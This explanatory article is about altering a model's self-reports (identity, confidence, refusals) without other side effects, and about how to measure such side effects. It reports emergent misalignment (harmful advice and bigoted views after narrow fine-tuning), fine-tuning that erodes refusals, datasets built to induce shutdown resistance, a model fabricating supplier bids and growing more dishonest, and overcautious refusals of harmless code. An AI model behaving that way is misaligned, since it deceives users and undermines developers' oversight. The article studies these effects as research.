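# Changing what a language model says about itself without changing what it does

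## The question and the tools for changing a model

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and some of that text is about the model itself. The model can name the company that built it, give a percentage chance that its answer is correct, or decline a request. Developers adjust these outputs after the main training run, either by training the model further or by directly altering the numbers inside it, and they usually want its other work to stay the same. How far they can do this is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the kind of statement, the method, and what researchers think to test.

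A company whose customers use its model mainly to write code may want to change how the model answers "What are you?", or make its answer to "Are you confident?" more modest, without changing the code it writes. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, faced a version of this problem with its open model Tülu 3. Its staff hand-wrote answers to 24 prompts, mostly so that the model would identify itself correctly, and repeated them until they made up 240 of the 939,344 examples in the first training stage, or about one in 3,900, according to the technical report, *Tulu 3* (2024). The model learned who made it, but Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that it also sometimes names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models, an unintended effect they traced to these few identity prompts.

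Developers have several reasons to want such changes. One is honesty towards users. The dataset behind *RealityTest* (2026) holds 1,956 questions that participants typed, in five languages, to find out what they were talking to, and 573 of them are as direct as "Are you an AI?". Its scenarios include financial scams and AI companionship, where a false answer could do real harm. Another, more commercial reason is product identity. *STEMMA* (2026), a framework for checking whether models identify themselves consistently, includes a test prompt from a customer who needs to know which model this is to manage a subscription, and who would be sent to a competitor's website by a wrong answer.

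Another aim is to make a model well calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Of a hundred answers given with 90% confidence, about ninety should be right. If only sixty are right, a developer will want the model to state lower confidence without giving worse answers.

Models also refuse harmless requests. Murray and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary PHP function called purchaseVoucher and treated the request as probably illegal. Their search tool also found needless refusals in GPT-5.1 and several other models from late 2025, but because it looks specifically for failures, its results don't show how often they happen in ordinary use. Some developers want models to refuse more harmful requests, and training for this can create a different problem. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning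 LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes how refusal training often lowers a model's reasoning scores, a loss known as the "safety tax".

### Three kinds of output

A self-report is a statement a model makes about its identity, its states, its tendencies, or what it did in an earlier answer. A self-report can be false while the model's other behavior stays the same. If Tülu 3 named Google as its maker, it would be wrong, but the code it writes could still be identical. Changing how a model describes itself may also change what it does, however. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on new accounts of what "I" refers to, and the models' choices in hypothetical scenarios about deletion and replacement shifted as well.

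Stated confidence is the likelihood a model gives, as a number or in words, that its answer is correct. It is distinct from the probabilities the network computes internally for each next word. A model can write "I'm about 60% sure" while assigning almost all of its internal probability to one answer. Stated confidence can also affect later decisions. A coding agent (a model that acts through software tools) may run another test after writing that it is unsure, or hand the task to a person. A developer who lowers the agent's stated confidence may therefore unintentionally cause more tests, longer runs and more interruptions.

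A refusal, a reply that declines a request, is both a statement and an act, so making a model refuse less often necessarily changes its behaviour. "Behaviour unchanged" therefore has to mean behaviour on *other* requests, and somebody has to decide which requests those are. This decision matters in the purchaseVoucher case. A developer who trains a model to refuse help with payment fraud will count the purchaseVoucher refusal as damage, while a test that groups all requests about payments together might count it as success.

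### Target effects and everything else

The target effect is the change in output that a developer intends a training run or edit to produce. Any other change in output from the same run or edit is an off-target effect. Selectivity is the size of the target effect compared with the off-target effects.

Ai2, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with and without safety data in the supervised stage. Leaving the data out lowered the average safety score by 18.4 points, from 93.1 to 74.7, while none of the eleven other benchmark scores changed by more than 1.9 points. The *Tulu 3* report calls the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest of the training data.

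Those scores did not catch everything, because a selectivity figure covers only the behaviors that somebody measured. One dataset that Ai2 lists under safety and non-compliance contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back. About 250 of them teach it to reject false claims about who invented something, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 went on to deny true claims as well, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They then retrained models on different mixtures of data. Removing the rejection examples or adding examples that accept true claims made the false denials rarer, which is good evidence that the data caused the fault.

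Off-target effects can change a model's capability or its disposition. Capability is how well a model performs a task that has right answers, such as writing a program that passes its unit tests. Disposition is how a model tends to respond when several answers are acceptable, such as whether it is optimistic or cautious, terse or expansive. Most benchmarks measure capability, so a change of disposition can pass unnoticed. It can also look like lost capability. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which call for one-word replies. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%, whereas Qwen2-7B, which lacked that training, barely changed. The questions were no harder, but Tülu 3's habit of answering briefly made it leave out the working it needed.

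### What there is to change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for each token, which the layers update as it passes through them, is called the residual stream. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers new to the subject, explains that each part of a layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what was there.

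A layer has two main parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block compares each token with the tokens before it and copies information from those that match. *Sightline* (2026) points out that this is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between token positions. The MLP block works on each token separately. It expands the token's numbers into a larger space, applies a simple non-linear function and projects the result back. MLP blocks hold most of a transformer's parameters, and *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) cites evidence that they store much of a model's factual knowledge.

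Both blocks use weight matrices, which are large grids of learned numbers. A model of the Llama 3 type has seven per layer, four in attention and three in the MLP. The architecture does not guarantee that a model's description of itself is in one matrix and its coding ability in another, because every block reads from a stream that all the earlier blocks have written to.

### Further training

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies the desired replies, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that each token of those replies becomes more probable. For a prompt x and a reply y, the quantity to minimise is

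L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. To change the answer to "What are you?", a developer writes a few hundred variants of the question with the preferred answer and runs this procedure. The loss counts every token, so tone, length and layout count as much as the fact that the developer had in mind.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A developer who wants calibrated confidence can reward high percentages on correct answers and low ones on wrong answers, without writing any replies. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) identify two differences from supervised training. The replies come from the model's own current distribution, and the algorithm makes poor replies less probable, whereas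 supervised training has no negative examples.

Real training pipelines use these methods in sequence. Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse replies), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Between the first stage and the last, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.2 to 87.6, while its average safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5. The drop in safety was unintended, and the stages differed in too many ways to identify which difference caused it.

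### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning may alter every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number that the developer picks, and the constant α sets the strength of the addition. Hao and Ho used r = 16 and α = 32, which multiplied BA by 2. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

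A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 entries each, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the full matrix. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a developer can add BA into W so that the model runs no slower, and can subtract it later to recover the original. The developer also chooses the target modules, which are the matrices that get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, while many later users adapt all seven, and the choice can matter for side effects.

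An adapter with few parameters can still have large effects on a model. The rank limits how many independent directions a change to a matrix can take, but not how far the matrix moves along them or how many prompts are affected. At rank 1, the adapter computes one feature of each incoming token and adds a fixed vector in proportion to it. It does this for every token of every request, whether the user asked about the model's identity or about a sorting algorithm.

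*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training a few numbers can change a model. The researchers shrank the adapter to 13 trainable numbers by fixing everything else in advance and sharing those numbers across many matrices. Reinforcement learning on the 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1. Full fine-tuning of all 7.6 billion parameters reached 55.2, so the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain. The researchers wanted this effect, so their result does not show that tiny adapters have large side effects, but it does rule out the argument that they are too small to have them.

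### Steering and direct edits

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that flow through the network while it runs. The usual recipe, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out, needs two sets of prompts, one that exhibits the behaviour to encourage and one that exhibits the behaviour to suppress. The researcher records the activations at a chosen layer, averages them within each set, and subtracts:

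v = mean(encourage) − mean(suppress)

When the model runs, its activation x at that layer becomes x + αv. Here α sets the strength of the change and is unrelated to the α in LoRA. Setting it to zero restores the original model. The method needs little data; *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour.

The same vector has different effects on different prompts. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect depends on the state to which the vector is added and on what the remaining layers do with it. A vector that makes a model sound less certain about history might not change its code, or might fill the code with defensive checks. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore scores steered models on both the target behaviour and three standard capability tests.

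Direct weight edits permanently change a model's matrices by calculation instead of training. Rank-one model editing (ROME), a well-known method for changing single facts, picks one MLP matrix and solves for the smallest adjustment that makes it return a new output for one input, such as the internal representation of a person's name. Another kind of edit removes a direction from a matrix's output. If v is a unit vector, replacing W with W − vvᵀW stops the matrix from writing anything along v.

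Steering and edits appeal to researchers because they target a specific place and direction in the model, which looks more precise than training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an intervention that changes the target behaviour is much weaker evidence than a precise identification of the mechanism behind it. A direction that lowers stated confidence may also encode other things.

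### A measure of how far a model has moved

All of these methods leave the developer with two models, the original and the changed one, and a need to compare them. Benchmark scores compare right and wrong answers. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the probabilities behind the answers. In words, it is the average surprise that the changed model adds when the text comes from the original. If π₀ is the original model, π the changed one, and y ranges over the possible replies to a prompt x, then

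KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart. Suppose the original answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and the changed model gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), about 0.23. Swapping the models gives about 0.31, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state its direction. Researchers normally average it over many prompts, and the choice of prompts matters just as much, because a low average over coding tasks doesn't show that the models give similar answers to medical questions.

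KL divergence is useful partly because it can be measured without an answer key. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence measured only on the *new* task predicted how much a model lost on unrelated benchmarks. A simple curve accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation, 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained on a straight-line fit. Part of the problem is that KL divergence counts every difference in wording, regardless of its importance. Replacing "sure" with "certainly" may increase it more than inserting a security hole into one program in ten thousand.

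## Why a narrow change can spread to other behaviour

A language model uses the same weights to produce all its outputs, so adjusting them to change one output can change others. For a single small training step, we can work out when this happens with a little calculus.

### Overlapping gradients

Let θ stand for the weights that a developer trains, and L for the loss on the target task, such as answering "What are you?". The gradient ∇L is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

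θ′ = θ − η∇L

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Now take another output f, for example the log-probability of a correct line of code. For a small step, the change in f is approximately its own gradient times the change in the weights:

f(θ′) − f(θ) ≈ ∇f · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇f · ∇L

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is zero, f stays where it was.

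Suppose a model has only two weights and the target gradient is (3, 4). An output with gradient (4, −3) has a dot product of 12 − 12 = 0 with the target gradient, so it does not change. An output with gradient (4, 3) has a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24, so with η = 0.01 it falls by 0.24. The target loss falls by 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25, which is only slightly more. The formula does not include the subject matter of the tasks, so training on identity questions affects code if their gradients overlap, however different the two tasks look.

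Restricting training to an adapter removes the frozen weights from the sum, which can reduce a side effect or create one. If the developer freezes the second weight in the example, only the first entry of each gradient counts. The output with gradient (4, 3) falls by 0.12 instead of 0.24, but the output with gradient (4, −3) also falls by 0.12, because the second weight no longer changes and so cannot cancel the effect of the first.

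In LoRA, B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B. If G_f and G_L are the gradients of f and L with respect to the original matrix W, then the first step changes f by

Δf ≈ −η(α/r)² ⟨G_f Aᵀ, G_L Aᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets are the dot product for matrices. Both gradients pass through the random matrix A before they meet. A random A preserves dot products on average, apart from their scale, so a low rank makes the overlap noisier but gives no reason to expect it to disappear. Matrices without an adapter contribute nothing, which is why the choice of target modules could matter.

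### What happens after the first step

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals, which would be unlikely in a model with billions of weights if gradients pointed in random directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d directions among n weights. If refusals depended on a thousand directions in a model with a billion weights, only about one millionth of the update's squared length would fall in those directions.

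Real gradients are not random, and gradients that start out perpendicular may not stay so. If the target gradient in the example turns from (3, 4) to (4, 3) during training, its dot product with (4, −3) goes from 0 to 7, and an output that looked safe begins to move. Springer and colleagues work this out by following the weights to second order:

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½t² (∇g) g

Here t is training time, g is the target gradient at the start, and ∇g describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component in the directions that refusals depend on, the t² term can move the weights in those directions. The damage, measured as KL divergence from the original model on safety prompts, grows with the square of the distance they move this way, because the divergence is at its minimum when training starts. It therefore grows at least as fast as t⁴, and at that rate doubling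 the training time multiplies it by sixteen.

That result covers only the early part of training, and it assumes that the original model is already optimal on safety and that the curvature points towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", which is true only where those conditions hold. Their experiments partly support the claim. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored how far each weight change went in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA it showed no clear relation to harm. Calculating the score also requires the finished weight change, so a developer can use the score only after training the model.

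*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients could identify dangerous examples in advance. It compared harmless training examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those whose gradients conflicted least, and a random sample. All three sets weakened refusals by similar amounts. After training on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. This is strong evidence against using gradients measured before training as a safety filter. It does not contradict the derivation, which covers only one small step. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA reduced the early damage, but less so with more training data.

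### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of a narrow change spreading is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models then suggested self-harm and voiced racist and sexist views when asked questions unrelated to code.

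Kaczér and colleagues reproduced the effect in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 5,400 training examples per run. Before training, a judge model rated 0.08% of Qwen's answers to general questions as misaligned. The figure rose to 19.75% after training on bad medical advice and to 4.01% after training on insecure code. Training on good medical advice produced no misaligned answers, but training on secure code raised the figure to 1.34%, so the security flaws explain only part of the insecure code's effect.

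These percentages can be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, shows that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways, and that a single rate can make lost capability look like a change in behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. Most of that rapid recovery came from a difference in the length of the training replies. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. The effect is real, but incidental features of a dataset can change its size and how long it appears to last.

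### Shared internal directions

One explanation for the spread is that different prompts use the same internal directions. In a single weight matrix, the gradient from one token is the product of two lists: the activations x that enter the matrix, and an error signal δ that gives the loss's sensitivity to each number that comes out. The dot product of the gradients from two tokens then splits into two factors:

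(δ₁ · δ₂)(x₁ · x₂)

Training on one prompt therefore affects another if the model represents the two similarly and the errors point in related directions. If either factor is zero, training on one prompt has no effect on the other through this matrix. Real prompts have many tokens and real models have many matrices, but the expression suggests that behaviour should change most on prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data.

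Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether a model fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code gives more harmful answers to prompts that are closer to its training data. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could answer harmfully, and used the original model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the centre of the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score the harmfulness of its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, meaning that closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

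The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the best layer in each model. For three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to lie closer to the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted the score for each question from the model's activations before the narrow training. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

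Bad datasets do not all seem to push a model along the same direction, as a stronger version of this explanation would require. Earlier work had found directions from different datasets with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The high similarities seem to reflect a common format, since both kinds of advice answer a person who asks what to do. When the researchers presented the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Removing a "misalignment direction" found in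 one model therefore cannot be relied on to reduce misalignment in a model trained on different data.

### Inferring a character

Another hypothesis is that the model infers from narrow data what kind of character it is meant to be. A language model first learns from text by many kinds of people, and to predict that text well it has to pick up who is likely to write what. Fine-tuning examples may then serve as evidence about the writer:

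P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malicious assistant starts out a million times less probable than a careful one, but is ten times as likely to write each insecure program. Six programs make the two equally probable, and nine make the malicious one a thousand times as probable. A malicious assistant would presumably give bad medical advice too. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out a version of this idea in 2026 as the "persona selection model".

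Some odd results fit the hypothesis well. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of outdated bird names that led a model to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, telling a model during training on bad medical advice that it was an evil, malicious assistant roughly halved its misalignment rate afterwards, from 19.75% to 9.75%. If the instruction already explains the bad advice, the advice carries less information about the model's usual character. But gradient overlap could also explain this result, because the instruction changes the activations during training and may move them away from those of ordinary prompts.

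Li and colleagues argue against the character account. They compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. Harmfulness fell with distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models (an average correlation of −0.75), but showed no such pattern on average in the others (−0.08 and +0.43). This makes a wholesale switch to one evil character unlikely, though a model could still adopt such a character in some contexts and not in others. The correlations also varied widely between models, and one of the four models told to be evil had a correlation of −0.66.

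In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two open models on narrow bad data and asked each resulting model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most named their real developer less often and gave many different accounts of themselves, in some cases dozens. In nearly every case, the model's ability to tell its own summaries from another model's fell to about chance. The researchers conclude that the training destabilises the existing character instead of installing a coherent evil one, and they report that training models to recognise their own writing works as a defence. Bad medical advice has nothing to do with who built a model, so the effect of training on it on self-reports is clearly off-target. The effect can also stay hidden, as it did in GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, which described itself normally until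 the researchers asked it to reply as a Python string.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn at least two lessons: "give bad advice" or "give bad advice about medicine". Models tend to learn the broader one. In a 2026 paper that Kaczér and colleagues summarise, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A likely reason is that the narrow lesson includes an extra condition, which doesn't improve the model's fit to the training data. Every example is medical, so a model that gives bad advice on all subjects fits them just as well.

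Zhang and colleagues looked for a training schedule that would teach a model only the narrow behaviour. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate fell, restarted or cycled. Among runs that fit the training data equally well, none behaved clearly better on other questions, and in most of their experiments misalignment grew as the training loss fell. The evidence is modest because the search covered one dataset and the schedules may all have led to the same solution. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment in an artificial set of six tasks spread further between subjects when the model had learned the task well. Well-learned tasks may rely on computations that several subjects share. If so, a model's most practised skills would be the most prone to side effects.

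A developer can make the condition worth learning by adding a penalty for changes elsewhere:

L_total = L_target + λ · average over x of KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Here π₀ is again the original model, x ranges over prompts unrelated to the target, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The broad lesson changes the answers to these prompts and so incurs the penalty, while the narrow one does not. The penalty and its gradient are both zero at the start of training, so the penalty has no effect until the answers begin to drift from those of π₀.

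The two-weight example shows how much preventing side effects can slow learning. Suppose the developer wants to keep the output with gradient (4, 3) unchanged. Removing the part of the target gradient that lies along (4, 3) leaves (−0.84, 1.12). A step against this remainder lowers the target loss by only 1.96η, compared with 25η before, so learning is about thirteen times slower. A real model has far more weights, and so more ways to learn the target behaviour without changing other outputs, but learning the narrow change can still be much slower than learning the broad one. The penalty also protects only the behaviour its prompts cover, and its effect may not last. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo's team suppressed the broad misalignment with a KL penalty, but that it returned after a little further training without the penalty.

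Kaczér and colleagues tested a different version, which computes the penalty on the training examples themselves. This hinders the model from learning the narrow behaviour as well as the broad one. They compared it with mixing 5% of ordinary examples into the training data, choosing examples to which already misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge rated as misaligned. Each figure comes from one run.

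| Training data | General questions: no defence | KL penalty | Mixed-in examples | Questions in the training domain: no defence | KL penalty | Mixed-in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.80 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 21.73 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 52.35 |
| Bad security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 18.23 |

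Both defences removed most of the spread, but only the mixed-in examples left the narrow behaviour intact. The penalty also stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators. Accuracy on the three altered versions stayed at 1% or below with the penalty, compared with 30% to 38% under ordinary training. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The mixed-in examples are encouraging for a developer who wants to change only self-reports, because they train the model to keep behaving normally elsewhere, which is roughly what a penalty on unrelated prompts is meant to do.

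### Predicting side effects from the data

If any of these explanations were complete, someone could read a dataset and predict what else training on it would change in a model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues built a large collection of datasets to test such predictions. They intended each dataset to look like ordinary training data but produce a chosen behaviour that would surprise someone who had read it. The eight behaviours included resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm, acting distressed and speaking as if in the 19th century.

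An automated search proposed datasets of about 150 prompts and replies, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on them, and kept improving the promising datasets. One of its four methods rewards each generated example for how much it would advance the chosen behaviour in a single training step. For a small step, this reward is the gradient overlap derived above, so the first-order account can at least help construct side effects. The search produced 9,119 candidates, and a stronger judge confirmed the behaviour in 6,575 of them. One of these contains everyday questions with no hint of distress, yet the model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the collection, 72% of the datasets had their effect in all five.

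For the prediction test, 21 machine learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. Many datasets produced several behaviours, so any of those counted as correct, and random guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers scored 63%, and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%.

The model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because when it missed the behaviour that a dataset was built for, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to produce. Someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. When only the intended behaviour counted, the model was still clearly better, scoring 57% against 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

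The search selected these datasets because their side effects were surprising, so the number of datasets does not show how common such effects are in ordinary training. Many of the effects were small, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again.

Ye and colleagues also write that a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after release, to increase dishonesty. Their source is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. It says training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents" inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. The passage does not mention a particular dataset or say when the company noticed the problem.

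Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, Opus 4.8 no longer showed the misconduct, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. At the highest effort setting it finished with $2,992, while Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937. The two models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic published no comparison in which only the business training changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much removing it contributed to either the better conduct or the weaker business performance. The company says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model honest. Combining the two remains difficult. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 in a Vending-Bench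 run while fabricating supplier bids.

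## How to measure effects outside the target

A developer who reports no side effects is claiming that the changed model is almost the same as the original on everything except the target. The usual evidence is that the two models' scores do not differ significantly on a few benchmarks. This evidence is weak because a test that is too small can miss a real difference.

In a typical check for side effects, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested a steered 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% with steering. The drop was about one standard error, so the paper reported it as not significant. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 1.3, so the data are compatible with either a harmless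 change or a serious one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result can mean that two methods are equivalent or that the experiment was too small.

### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose a developer trains a model to state lower confidence, then gives the original and the changed model the same 1,000 questions. Thirty answers go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 1.0 point. For n questions, of which b go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right,

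fall in accuracy = (b − c)/n

standard error = (1/n) · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the variance behind this formula, building on McNemar's 1947 test. Only the questions on which the two models' scores differ carry information about which model is better. Here the standard error is √49.9/1,000, or about 0.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4. The interval includes zero, so the fall is not significant, but this does not show that accuracy was preserved. If the developer had promised to keep any loss within 2 points, the data would not show that the promise was kept, because the 90% interval, which is the relevant one for this purpose, still includes a loss of 2.2 points.

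If 100 answers instead go from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by 1.0 point, so a table of benchmark scores would show the same number for both models. But 19% of the items changed instead of 5%. The standard error doubles to 1.4 points, and the wider 90% interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.3.

The calculation needs a record of each answer. With only the two totals, and accuracy near 80%, the standard error in the original example would be 1.8 points instead of 0.7. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept individual outcomes but did not link them across conditions, so it could not run paired tests. Questions that share a passage or paraphrase one another are not independent, and the standard error should account for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on one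 reading test.

### Equivalence margins and minimum detectable effects

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing changed. The developer picks a margin, the largest difference that would still count as no change, and must show that the true difference is smaller. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against a gain as large. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. For capability, where a gain is acceptable, the test against a loss is enough, and statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Disposition requires both tests, since users may dislike a more cautious model as much as a more reckless one.

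A developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards can determine the verdict. The worked example fails with a margin of 2 points and passes with 2.5. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, added a margin of 7 points after the main outcomes were known, but it labels the analysis exploratory. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by giving the tightest margin that the data support. By that method, the margin would be 2.2 points for the model with 50 changed answers and 3.3 for the one with 190.

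A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean puzzles with a margin of 10 points. Four models showed significant gaps, none larger than 4.8 points, and all four passed as equivalent. Ten points is a generous margin. At 3 points, the model with the largest gap would have failed.

Before running a test, a developer should also know its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would find most of the time. With the usual settings (an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm), this is 2.8 standard errors, or 2.0 points with 50 changed answers and 3.9 with 190. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Showing equivalence can require even more questions. If the true loss is 1 point and 5% of answers change, a test needs about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance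 of showing that the loss is under 2 points.

Asking each question several times also helps when answers vary between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

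### An example of careful reporting

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning when small models learn to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Their reporting is a good example for anyone measuring side effects, although they were not looking for any. Before any run, they set a margin of 2 points, roughly two standard errors for one model on their 1,709 test prompts. Basing the margin on the test's precision is defensible, but it doesn't account for how many extra mistakes a user would accept.

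They trained 15 models with each method, using different random seeds, which set the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, a difference of 2.06 points with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The interval excludes zero, so full fine-tuning did better under these settings, but it contains the equivalence margin, so they called the equivalence test inconclusive. They reported that a margin of 1 point would have given "not equivalent" and a margin of 3 points "equivalent".

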